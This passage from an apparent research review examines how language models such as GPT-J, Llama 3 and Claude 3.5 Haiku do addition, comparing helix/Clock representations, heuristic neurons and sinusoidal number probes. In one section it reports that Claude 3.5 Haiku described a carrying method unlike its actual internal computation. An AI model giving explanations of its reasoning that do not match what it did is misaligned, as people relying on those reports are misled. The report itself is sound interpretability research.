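GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark ranked the heads by total effect and patched the top ones together. Patching 17 heads was enough to reach 80% of the effect of patching all 448. They kept the top 20, which reached 83.9%.

They expected some heads to move the operands $a$ and $b$ to "=" and others to write the answer to the logits. For each head they calculated two confidence scores:

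$$c_{a,b} = \left(1-\frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}\right)\frac{\mathrm{helix}(a,b)}{\mathrm{helix}(a,b,a+b)}, \qquad c_{a+b} = \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{helix}(a+b)}{\mathrm{helix}(a,b,a+b)}.$$

DE and TE are the direct and total effects. Each helix term is the effect that remains when a fit using only that term's helices replaces the head's output. A head scores high as an operand head if its effect is mostly indirect and the helices for $a$ and $b$ account for it, and high as an answer head if its effect is mostly direct and the helix for $a+b$ accounts for it. The heads that score lowest on both measures count as "mixed" heads.

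| Type | Heads | Layers | Tokens they attend to | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | 11 | 9–14, plus one each in 16 and 18 | $a$ and $b$ | helices of $a$ and $b$, to later MLPs |
| Answer | 5 | 24–26, plus one in 19 | "=" | helix of $a+b$, to the logits |
| Mixed | 4 | 15–18 | $a$, $b$ and "=" | all three helices, to later MLPs |

They tested these categories by restricting the heads. Operand heads could output only the helices for $a$ and $b$, and answer heads could output only the helix for $a+b$ and affect only the logits. Together with four mixed heads, the restricted heads preserved almost 80% of the effect of the 20 real heads, or roughly two thirds of the effect of all 448.

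The second stage is therefore well supported, though the boundaries between the categories of heads are not sharp. With no mixed heads, the restricted heads still preserved 70% of the effect, so the count of four mixed heads depends on the threshold. The count matters because the mixed heads are the only heads that might help create the helix for $a+b$. They take input from operand heads and earlier MLPs.

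### Eleven MLPs

The MLPs had larger effects than the heads, and patching 11 of the 28 at "=" (MLPs 14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) gave 95% of the effect of patching them all. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the helix for $a+b$ fitted the output steadily better, and most of the effect was indirect. From layer 19 on, the helix fitted less well and more of the effect was direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the earlier group builds the answer helix and the later group translates it into an answer.

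An earlier study of GPT-J found a similar division without assuming any particular shape. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched attention and MLP outputs between arithmetic questions, using all four operations. When the two questions had different answers, the largest effects at the last token came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20. When the answers were the same, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, the effect of these MLPs dropped sharply but the effect of attention hardly changed. This indicates that the MLPs carry information about the result and attention carries information about the operands.

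When the two prompts had the same answer, the remaining MLP effects were largest in layers 14 to 18. If these layers wrote only a helix for $a+b$, swapping their outputs between 25 + 7 and 14 + 18 should make no difference. Their output must therefore also include information about the individual operands, which is consistent with the computation still being under way in those layers.

### Attention in GPT-2-XL and GPT-J

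Earlier filtering experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggested that in GPT-2-XL, attention computes the last digits of the sum while the MLPs supply its approximate size. In GPT-J, by contrast, the MLPs seem to build the helix for $a+b$ at every period, and attention mainly moves information.

The methods may account for part of the difference, since Zhou and colleagues could not tell from their filters whether a component computed its output or copied it. GPT-J's five answer heads write waves in $a+b$ to the logits, but path patching showed that they depend mainly on earlier MLPs. Under the logit lens, which Zhou and colleagues applied to GPT-2-XL, such heads would appear to do the modular addition themselves.

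The prompts also differed. In "37+45=", only the vectors at 45 and "=" can contain information about both numbers. Zhou and colleagues' questions were longer, which gave MLPs more places to work out a digit for attention to copy. The models may still add differently, especially since Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on addition. Stolfo and colleagues found that attention brings in the operands and MLPs then produce the result, as in GPT-J, when they tested Pythia-2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, but they did not test GPT-2-XL.

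### 4,587 neurons

GPT-J's MLPs contain about 459,000 neurons, too many to patch one at a time. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead used attribution patching, which estimates each neuron's total effect from the gradient of the output. They kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons, and replaced the rest with their averages. GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. Almost three quarters of the 4,587 neurons were in the 11 important MLPs.

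They then studied each neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum it receives before its nonlinearity. As a function of $a+b$, the preactivations most often had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For each neuron, they fitted

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[\, c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{T,t})\right)\right].$$

The formula models each neuron's preactivation as the sum of a linear term and four waves in each of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. It uses 27 parameters per neuron, compared with 10,000 possible prompts. When the fitted values replaced the real preactivations, GPT-J kept roughly 75% of its performance. Its accuracy with the real preactivations was 80%, so it still answered about 60% of prompts correctly. The formula fitted the more influential neurons better.

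The fits to the neurons also changed at layer 19, from relying mainly on waves in $a$ and $b$ to relying mainly on waves in $a+b$. About 700 neurons accounted for 80% of the direct effect of the whole set, and 84% of those neurons were in layer 19 or later.

These results support the fourth stage more than the third. The formula for a late neuron contains $a+b$, so the patch sets that neuron's input from the true sum, regardless of what the earlier neurons computed. A model whose early neurons failed to add could still do fairly well in this test. The periodic inputs are also less surprising than they seem, because a preactivation is a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream. If the vector at "=" consists largely of three helices, most neurons will receive periodic inputs.

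### Errors of ten

GPT-J gets 19.5% of the sums wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers are numbers. Of these wrong numbers, 45.7% are too small by exactly 10 and 27.9% are too large by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered two explanations. GPT-J might fail to carry when it builds the helix for $a+b$, or it might build the helix correctly and later layers might decode it incorrectly.

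A failed carry in 37 + 45 would give 72. If failed carries were the usual cause of answers that are too small by 10, these answers should be especially common when the units digits add up to 10 or more. A chi-squared test showed no significant tendency of this kind. The test included at least 400 such errors, so it would probably have detected a strong tendency. Failed carries also cannot explain the answers that are too large by 10.

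This result fits the Clock method, which does not carry digits. A method that added the units and tens separately would have to carry, and would probably make carrying errors sometimes.

After rejecting a failed carry as the explanation for GPT-J's errors, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined how the model reads out its answer. They applied the logit lens to the 693 neurons with the largest direct effects and found that most raised and lowered scores in a periodic pattern across candidate answers. A neuron whose input had a main period of 10 in $a+b$ often affected the candidates' scores with the same period. The patterns were too complicated to describe with simple sines and cosines. In the final logits, 10 was the most common dominant period, so the numbers 10 above and below the correct answer also had high scores.

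The logits also tended to be lower for larger candidates, which would explain why GPT-J's answers are more often too small than too large, and why it does worse with large addends. This explanation is plausible, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not remove the downward slope to see whether the two kinds of error became equally common.

Even if GPT-J's mistakes don't come from a failed carry, they could still come from an error in building the helix for $a+b$. On the period-100 circle, 82 and 92 are 36° apart, so an error of more than 18° in the angle for a sum of 82 would make 72 or 92 score higher than 82.

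### The step from two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know how GPT-J turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. They hypothesize that it uses identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, but they could not isolate this computation. They add that the discoverers of the Clock could not either.

The earlier gap was smaller, however. Nanda and colleagues read the required products directly from the neurons' outputs. For one of their five frequencies, the projection that should equal a multiple of $\cos(x+y)$ was

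$$44.6\cos x\cos y - 43.6\sin x\sin y.$$

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the coefficients here meet that condition to within about 2%. Removing everything from the neurons' outputs except the waves in $a+b$ reduced the loss by 77%. Yip and colleagues point out that this analysis doesn't explain how the MLP produces these outputs from its inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark report no comparable products from GPT-J's neurons.

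In layers 14 to 18, a typical neuron receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. According to McCracken and colleagues, neurons in small networks receive the same kind of input whether the network uses the Clock or the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle and then doubles the angle. The algorithms differ in what happens after that, so the inputs to the neurons cannot distinguish them.

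One could test GPT-J for the Pizza algorithm with the kind of evidence that Zhong and colleagues used. On the period-10 circle, 37 and 42 lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre. If GPT-J uses the Pizza algorithm, the period-10 wave in its logits should vanish for 37 + 42, whereas under the Clock algorithm it should be as strong as for any other pair. Kantamneni and Tegmark report no such test.

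### What it can mean to "use the Clock"

A model uses the Clock in the strict sense if it multiplies the sines and cosines of two angles and combines the products. As of early 2025, nobody had shown that GPT-J does this. In a looser sense, a model uses the Clock if it represents both addends as angles and produces the angle of their sum by any method. There is good evidence that GPT-J does this, since fitted helices can replace much of what its attention heads write and its late neurons receive.

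The looser sense has some theoretical support. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) treats a pair of points, one on each of two circles, as a single point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Modular addition maps the torus to a single circle, sending each pair to the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. The paper hypothesizes that Clock and Pizza networks approximate this same map and differ only in their intermediate steps. If so, we can say that GPT-J computes the map even if we don't know which steps it takes. But the label "Clock" would then no longer distinguish the algorithm from Pizza, its best-known rival.

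Even in the looser sense, the claim is weaker for Llama-3.1-8B. A helix fits the addend $a$ well there, but the helix for $a+b$ fits the vector at "=" considerably worse than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, although Llama is the most accurate of the three. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that all three models use the Clock, but they think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because of its gated MLPs. In the accompanying blog post, Subhash Kantamneni says that language models probably combine several algorithms. Llama's gates may make multiplication easier, since *Arithmetic in the Wild* later found neurons in Llama that appear to use the gates to combine the two inputs.

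Under either sense of the term, the rules inside the MLPs could be general or narrow. A few neurons could compute the angle of the sum for every pair of numbers, or thousands could each handle a limited set of pairs and together produce the same helix.

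## October 2024 to March 2025: heuristics and lookup tables as rival accounts

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with thousands of narrow rules, rather than by following one general procedure or memorizing every sum. They call each rule a heuristic and the whole collection a "bag of heuristics". Four months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the Clock for language models. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they give rival descriptions of some of the same weights.

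Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama3-8B and found similar results in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-70B. They used questions without instructions, such as "226-68=", with numbers up to 300 and all four arithmetic operations. Llama3-8B got 97% of the additions right but GPT-J only 23%, far below the 80.5% it reached when given smaller numbers and an instruction. They analyzed only questions that the model answered correctly.

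### Two hundred neurons per layer

Activation patching showed that six attention heads are enough for addition in Llama3-8B. Three of them serve all four operations. One copies the first number to the "=" position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. A linear probe could recover the answer accurately only at the "=" position, and only from layer 16 on. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer, much as the middle and late MLPs do in GPT-J.

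They then patched individual neurons and kept the 200 most influential in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, while setting the others to their averages. This preserved most of the correct answer's score. The score is the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, rescaled so that the intact model gets 1 and a fully averaged one gets 0. This measure is lenient because the score can stay close to 1 even when a wrong answer's logit is slightly higher than the correct one's.

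The important neurons differ between operations. Each operation has 3,200 of them, and roughly 45% are unique to it. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of each neuron for every pair of numbers and saw five kinds of pattern:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | Sums from 240 to 270 |
| Modulo | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | Addends that leave 2 when divided by 5 |
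| Pattern | The digits match a template | Sums with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, raises the score of 0 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Quotients of 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons raise the scores of suitable answers directly. For example, the neuron for sums from 240 to 270 most strongly promotes 254, 255 and 253. Others respond to only one of the two numbers and seem to supply information to later layers. For 226 − 68, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 raises the score of 158 slightly, and so do many other neurons. The answer gets the highest score because it satisfies more of the active rules than any other candidate.

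### Matching a neuron to a rule

To test whether a neuron matched a rule satisfied by $k$ questions, Nikankin and colleagues took the $k$ questions on which the neuron was most active and counted how many satisfied the rule. If at least 60% did, the neuron matched the rule. For rules about the result, they instead ranked the questions by the neuron's activity multiplied by its effect on the correct answer's logit. A neuron could match several rules. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation implement a heuristic.

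The 91% is less impressive than it sounds because a neuron can match any of many rules. The moduli that Nikankin and colleagues list allow 249 modulo rules alone. Some rules are also so broad that a neuron could get most of the way to the matching threshold by chance. Half of all numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would still overlap with the rule for even numbers about 50% of the time. They chose the threshold after estimating the number of misclassified neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns that people find easy to recognize.

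### Knocking out rules

Ablations provide stronger evidence. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set all matching neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 questions that satisfied the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the questions that satisfied the rule, and by less on the others. They say accuracy did not collapse because many neurons fail to respond to some of the questions their rule covers, and because every question activates several unrelated rules.

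In the next experiment, the researchers listed the rules that each arithmetic question satisfied and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons associated with other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

These experiments show that the neurons matter and that the labels help predict which questions need them. They are weaker evidence that the neurons act as separate rules. The neurons matched to a question tend to be active on it, and zeroing an active neuron changes the computation more than zeroing an inactive one. The results would therefore likely be the same if the neurons were parts of a single algorithm.

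Llama3-8B's errors do not seem to come from missing rules. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the questions the model got wrong satisfied slightly more rules than the ones it got right, but the heuristic neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

Pythia's saved training checkpoints also showed no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. The final set of neurons formed gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000, and knocking out matched neurons badly damaged performance at every checkpoint. In the small network studied by Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, the Clock had replaced memorized answers.

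### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mixture of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in 2024. Later Claude models may do addition differently.

The researchers used attribution graphs. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million units called features, of which only about 235 are active at a typical token. Most features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, removed the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand. Because the substitute reproduces the MLPs imperfectly, the resulting graph is a hypothesis about the real model. They tested it by changing features and observing the output.

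For "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main paths, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its last digit. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for a 6 and a 9 in the units place activate a lookup feature for the pair 6 + 9, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

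The rough path can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer, and here it is off by 3. Zhou and colleagues found that long and short waves divide the work the same way in GPT-2-XL, though here the last digit comes from something like a memorized table of one-digit sums.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing the sign of chosen features:

| Features reversed | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
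| Number ending in 6 | 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | 91 |
| Lookup for 6 + 9 | Probability spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | Probability spreads more widely |

The answer 98 has the correct tens digit and the units digit of 9 + 9, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the 6. The same logic predicts 92 in the second row, from 6 + 6, but the model gave 91, so this logic only partly explains the exact wrong answers. The evidence that the paths are separate is clearer. Suppressing the units features left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not affect the units path.

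The lookup feature for 6 + 9 covers a narrow set of digits but applies in very different texts. Besides sums written with a plus sign, it is active in a list of academic references, where the model predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume is 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

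Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, treat the two paths as complementary parts of one computation because neither can determine the answer alone. On this reading, a collection of rules can be a procedure if the rules fit together.

### What the model wrote about its method

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the short prompt, with an approximate path and a units path.

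The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating training text in which people describe carrying, but it learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, whatever internal steps produced them. A language model's own description of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence in this debate.

### Why adding takes an intermediate step

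The lookup features also solve a mathematical problem. Before its nonlinearity, an ordinary neuron or transcoder feature at "=" computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If attention has copied in $a$ and $b$ separately, this has the form

$$p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b),$$

and it follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

If a neuron is active whenever the sum is 5, both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the neuron is also active for a sum of 4 or 6. No single step of this kind can therefore detect a sum in general. But a neuron can detect one pair, such as a 6 and a 9, and a later neuron can combine all the pairs with the same sum.

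The Clock needs an intermediate step for the same reason. Lookup features can even use its waves. Take a neuron whose input is

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a-6)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(b-9)}{10}.$$

A neuron whose input is 2 when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and at most 1.81 for any other pair of last digits, acts as a lookup entry for 6 + 9 if its threshold is 1.9. With a lower threshold, it also responds to neighbouring pairs and becomes one of many overlapping contributions to a smooth function. Kantamneni and Tegmark's periodic fits to GPT-J's neurons describe inputs of this general form, so they are compatible with a lookup table.

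### One neuron, two descriptions

Consider a neuron that is active when the sum leaves remainder 2 after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a modulo heuristic. But a function of the remainder has only five values, and one can write this one exactly as a sum of waves. If $s$ is the sum and the neuron outputs 1 for remainder 2 and 0 otherwise, its output is

$$\frac15 + \frac25\cos\frac{2\pi(s-2)}{5} + \frac25\cos\frac{4\pi(s-2)}{5}.$$

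The waves have periods 5 and 2.5, both of which Zhou and colleagues had found in GPT-2-XL. Conversely, a ReLU neuron with a threshold of 0.31 turns a pure period-5 wave that peaks at 2 into the rule, because the wave's values at zero, one and two steps from the peak are 1, 0.31 and −0.81.

The classification method does not distinguish between the two. For the pure wave, the top fifth of questions are exactly those whose sum leaves remainder 2, so the wave matches the modulo rule perfectly. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 64.5 also perfectly matches the rule "tens digit 6". The 91% figure is therefore compatible with a model that adds entirely with waves.

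The small networks that Yip and colleagues studied show that the same mechanism can look different depending on the level of description. The neurons together added angles, but someone who classified them one at a time might well have called them heuristics.

### Experiments that could separate rules from waves

The traditional test for an algorithm is whether it generalizes to unseen pairs. In a language model, these have to be unseen pairs of digits, because a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, gives the correct units digit for every sum, including sums the model has never seen. To distinguish the table from a circle, one would train a model on text in which a number ending in 6 is never added to one ending in 9. A table would lack that entry, but angles learned from the other pairs would still give 5. Nobody can run this test on a finished model such as Llama3-8B,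 whose training data almost certainly included every pair of digits.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for heuristic neurons in three Llama 3 models using equations, word problems and Python code. The most important neurons overlapped across the formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may already contain the answer, so this result does not show how the neurons computed it. The overlap shows that the model reuses the same late-layer neurons across formats, which is consistent with either a general algorithm or a collection of rules.

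A more direct test would check whether the output changes smoothly with the input angle. In "37+45=", one could rotate the period-10 coordinates of 37 by 18°, halfway to 38. If the model adds angles, the period-10 angle of the sum should also move by 18°, and this circle should support 82 and 83 equally. If the model uses sharply separated rules, the sum's angle should stay near its old value and then jump as the rotation increases. Neither Nikankin and colleagues nor Kantamneni and Tegmark report such an experiment. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues found that a half-step along the circle had almost no effect on the model's prediction, so one can't assume smoothness.

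Neurons that share a period could also carry out an algorithm together. If there are five modulo-5 neurons, one for each remainder, and their outputs point in directions 72° apart in the right order, then whichever neuron is active, the output has the angle of the correct sum. Such a complete and ordered set carries out the Clock in the looser sense, even though each neuron is a heuristic. An unplanned collection would probably leave gaps and handle some remainders better than others. Classifying neurons individually cannot distinguish these cases, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* later found groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, sorted by period, that jointly point to the answer.

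### Where the disagreement remains

The best evidence for the Clock is that, at some layers, a fitted helix for $a+b$ can replace GPT-J's whole state vector at "=". If the model used thousands of unrelated rules, there would be no obvious reason for their combined output to have such a simple form.

The best evidence for heuristics comes from neurons that the helix does not describe. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to differences that are multiples of 8, which is not a decimal period. Others respond when the two numbers are equal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features respond to results that begin with 9 or 95, and the Anthropic researchers say that these have no simple description as waves. Neurons for narrow ranges such as 240 to 270 are more ambiguous evidence, because a model could use them to read the answer from a helix after computing the sum.

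The rules can also be organized by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B for the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. Replacing the units group's activity in 347 + 231 with that from 261 + 512 can change the answer from 578 to 573. Swaps of the units group produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of cases. In a small survey of the most selective neurons, one that responds to even results belonged to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be fragments of these digit circuits, although the survey was too informal to show this for the whole bag of heuristics.

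The two accounts, as first presented, are partly compatible. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features contribute to addition and that some heuristics rely on them, but they think the features are only part of the mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that the Clock "could be one method of an ensemble". They point out that even one-layer transformers can learn the Pizza instead, that models with digit tokens need additional steps, and that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. The literature still treats the two accounts as opposites, as when *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists the Clock as evidence for algorithms and the bag of heuristics as an opposing view.

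If models do combine methods, it is still unclear how much each contributes. In GPT-J, replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with periodic fits lowers performance by about a quarter. Some of that loss may come from rules that periodic functions cannot express, and some from imperfect fits. Separating these causes would require removing only the neurons that periodic functions fail to describe and checking which sums the model then gets wrong.

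## 2025: reading sinusoidal number codes across model families

Most of the evidence for sinusoidal number codes had come from GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and a few other models. In 2025, two overlapping groups of researchers asked how precisely newer models represent numbers, and whether models from different developers learn the same code. They studied OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3 from Meta and Phi 4 from Microsoft. Each model has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999.

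### Decoding numbers the probe has never seen

An embedding table contains only one vector per number, which makes it awkward to probe. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for each possible answer, so if 42 is missing from its training data, it has no weights for 42 and cannot recognize it. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, avoided this problem by computing the weights from the number itself:

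$$f_{\sin}(\mathbf{x}) = (W_{\text{out}} S)^\top (W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the embedding, and $S$ is a fixed table of the values of many sines and cosines at each number. The learned matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compresses the embedding to 100 dimensions, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns each number's sine and cosine values into another 100-dimensional vector. The probe scores each number by the dot product of the two vectors and picks the number with the highest score. Since $S$ always has a column for 42, the probe can recognize 42 if its embedding follows the same pattern as the others.

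For comparison, they tried a linear probe, $\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{x} + b$, rounded to the nearest whole number, and a version on a logarithmic scale, $\exp(\mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{x} + b) - 1$. They also tried a probe that replaced the waves in the sinusoidal probe with each number's binary digits. They divided the numbers into 20 groups and tested each group with probes trained on the other 19.

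The sinusoidal probe was consistently more accurate than the others and nearly perfect on almost every model. On Llama 3 1B it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, for an accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so the result depends on a real regularity in the embeddings.

Kadlčík and colleagues see this as contradicting earlier work that described the number code as linear. But a linear probe has to land within 0.5 of the right value on a scale of 1,000, so its failures show only that the line is imprecise. The binary probe is a fairer comparison, though a model trained on decimal text is unlikely to use a binary code. They did not try a decimal version with a separate entry for each digit in each place. Waves can describe such a code too, so the sinusoidal probe's success is good evidence that the embeddings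 are precise and regular, but weaker evidence that the numbers lie on circles.

### OLMo 2 32B and the cost of a misread number

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The sinusoidal probe did poorly on its embeddings, which showed little of the wave pattern visible in the other models. Yet it got more than 99% of the answers right when Kadlčík and colleagues asked eight models to add numbers below 500 and subtract numbers below 1,000. For six of the models, they also counted how many of the wrong answers involved a number that the probe had misread:

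| Model | Addition errors | Of these, with a misread number | Subtraction errors | Of these, with a misread number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | – | 0.37% | – |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
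| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | – | 0.00% | – |

A model can evidently add well without clean sinusoidal patterns in its embedding table. OLMo 2 32B might still form them in later layers, since a helix fit GPT-J's number representations much better after the first layer than before it.

The shares of errors mean little unless compared with how often the misread numbers appeared in the questions. In Llama 3 1B, misread numbers were associated with more mistakes in addition but not in subtraction. Only one of its four misread numbers, 4, could occur in the addition questions. It occurs in 0.4% of the possible pairs but was involved in 4.61% of the errors, more than eleven times its share of pairs. In subtraction, the misread numbers 4, 977 and 999 occur in 0.6% of pairs but were involved in only 0.39% of errors.

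The researchers next tried to repair the four embeddings by freezing the probe and adjusting each embedding by gradient descent until the probe decoded it correctly. The error rate on additions involving these tokens, as inputs or as the answer, fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. For multiplication, it fell from 8.5% to 7.7%. The experiment is small, as they acknowledge, but it intervenes directly on the embeddings, and when the repaired token is an input, the model still has to do the arithmetic. A useful control would be to move the embeddings the same distance toward a target from the binary probe.

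### Sixty-three shared frequencies

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, compared the embeddings of eight models. For each model, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of number tokens, then measured how well these similarities correlated between models. They used similarities because the models have different numbers of dimensions and no shared axes, so their vectors can't be compared entry by entry. A high correlation means that if 27 is closer to 37 than to 32 in one model, it is probably closer in another too. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens, although some of the Phi models agreed less well with the rest.

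They also took the Fourier transform of each model's number embeddings and ranked the frequencies by strength. The 63 strongest were the same in all the models, whereas two random selections of 63 from about 500 frequencies would share only about 8. But they chose 63 because it was the largest number at which agreement was perfect, so the number itself has no special significance.

The agreement is also limited evidence about the shape of the code. Any code for the last two digits, circular or not, has all its power at multiples of 1/100, which gives 50 frequencies. A smooth trend with the size of the number adds several of the lowest frequencies. Two models could therefore agree on most of the 63 frequencies while arranging the digits differently. Fu and colleagues later showed that a shared spike does not necessarily mean the residue is easy to read.

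### Following the waves through the layers

An embedding shows what a model starts with. To find out whether the waves survive, Štefánik and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream at number tokens. Besides the probe with fixed waves, they used one that learns its own. It gives each candidate $n$ the score

$$\sum_j A_j \sin(\omega_j n + \phi_j)\,(W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})_j,$$

where the probe learns the amplitude $A_j$, frequency $\omega_j$ and phase $\phi_j$ of each wave along with the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$. Each wave goes with one direction in the model's internal state, so a circle takes two waves of the same frequency, a quarter turn apart. A penalty on the amplitudes pushes the probe to use as few waves as possible.

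The sinusoidal probes were tested on recipes, dates, medical codes and word problems as well as bare sums. In the natural texts, random numbers from 0 to 999 replaced the originals so that common numbers would not dominate the results, and 100 numbers were kept out of training. Across six models, accuracy on the held-out numbers was above 90% in most layers and types of text, and above 70% in all but three cases. The low scores were mostly in the first and last layers.

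A probe trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers too. In three models, probes trained on all layers except one scored between 95% and 100% on the missing layer, as long as that layer wasn't the first or last. The researchers conclude that a model represents numbers in much the same way throughout its computation, and they attribute this mainly to the residual stream. The attention output largely lost the sinusoidal pattern, and the MLP partly rebuilt it. The consistency therefore doesn't necessarily mean that every layer uses the pattern, since many may leave it unchanged.

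The probes needed only a few sinusoidal features in the middle layers of Llama 3 1B but many more in its input and output embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the extra features help the output keep a thousand tokens well apart, which the inner layers don't have to do. OLMo 2 7B and Phi 4 15B, however, used many features in the middle layers too.

Probes trained on sums did not transfer well to natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. The waves are present in both settings, so a probe trained only on sums probably relies partly on features specific to sums. The researchers warn against generalizing broadly from synthetic prompts. That warning applies to most of the causal work on addition, including the helix experiments, which used a single short template for each model.

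### Steering toward the right answer

In 2026, Štefánik and colleagues published a revised version, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, with an experiment that changed the model's internal state. They used gradient descent to construct a vector that the probe decodes as the correct answer to an arithmetic question. They then moved the model's state toward this vector, with a factor $\alpha$ controlling the strength of the change. With the best $\alpha$ for each setup, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

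Since the target is the known right answer, the experiment gives the model the result it failed to compute, so it isn't a practical remedy. A correction shows that the rest of the network can turn a wave-shaped vector into the right token. This supports the last stage of Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, in which later layers decode a helix into logits. It does not show that the model uses waves to multiply or divide, or that distorted waves caused its errors.

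Surprisingly, at least 70% of the multiplication errors and 58% of the division errors remained after steering, even though it supplied the answer. Later layers may have overwritten the change, or the constructed vector may have been too unlike the states the model normally produces.

One could test whether the sinusoidal form matters by pushing the state toward the average of the model's own states for the same answer and checking whether that works equally well. To test whether imprecise waves cause errors, one could sharpen the waves already present by moving the state to the nearest number the probe can decode, right or wrong. The repair of the four Llama embeddings is closer to this second test than steering is, because it moves each number's embedding toward that number's own value rather than toward the answer to a question.

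### Gradual refinement or sudden arrival

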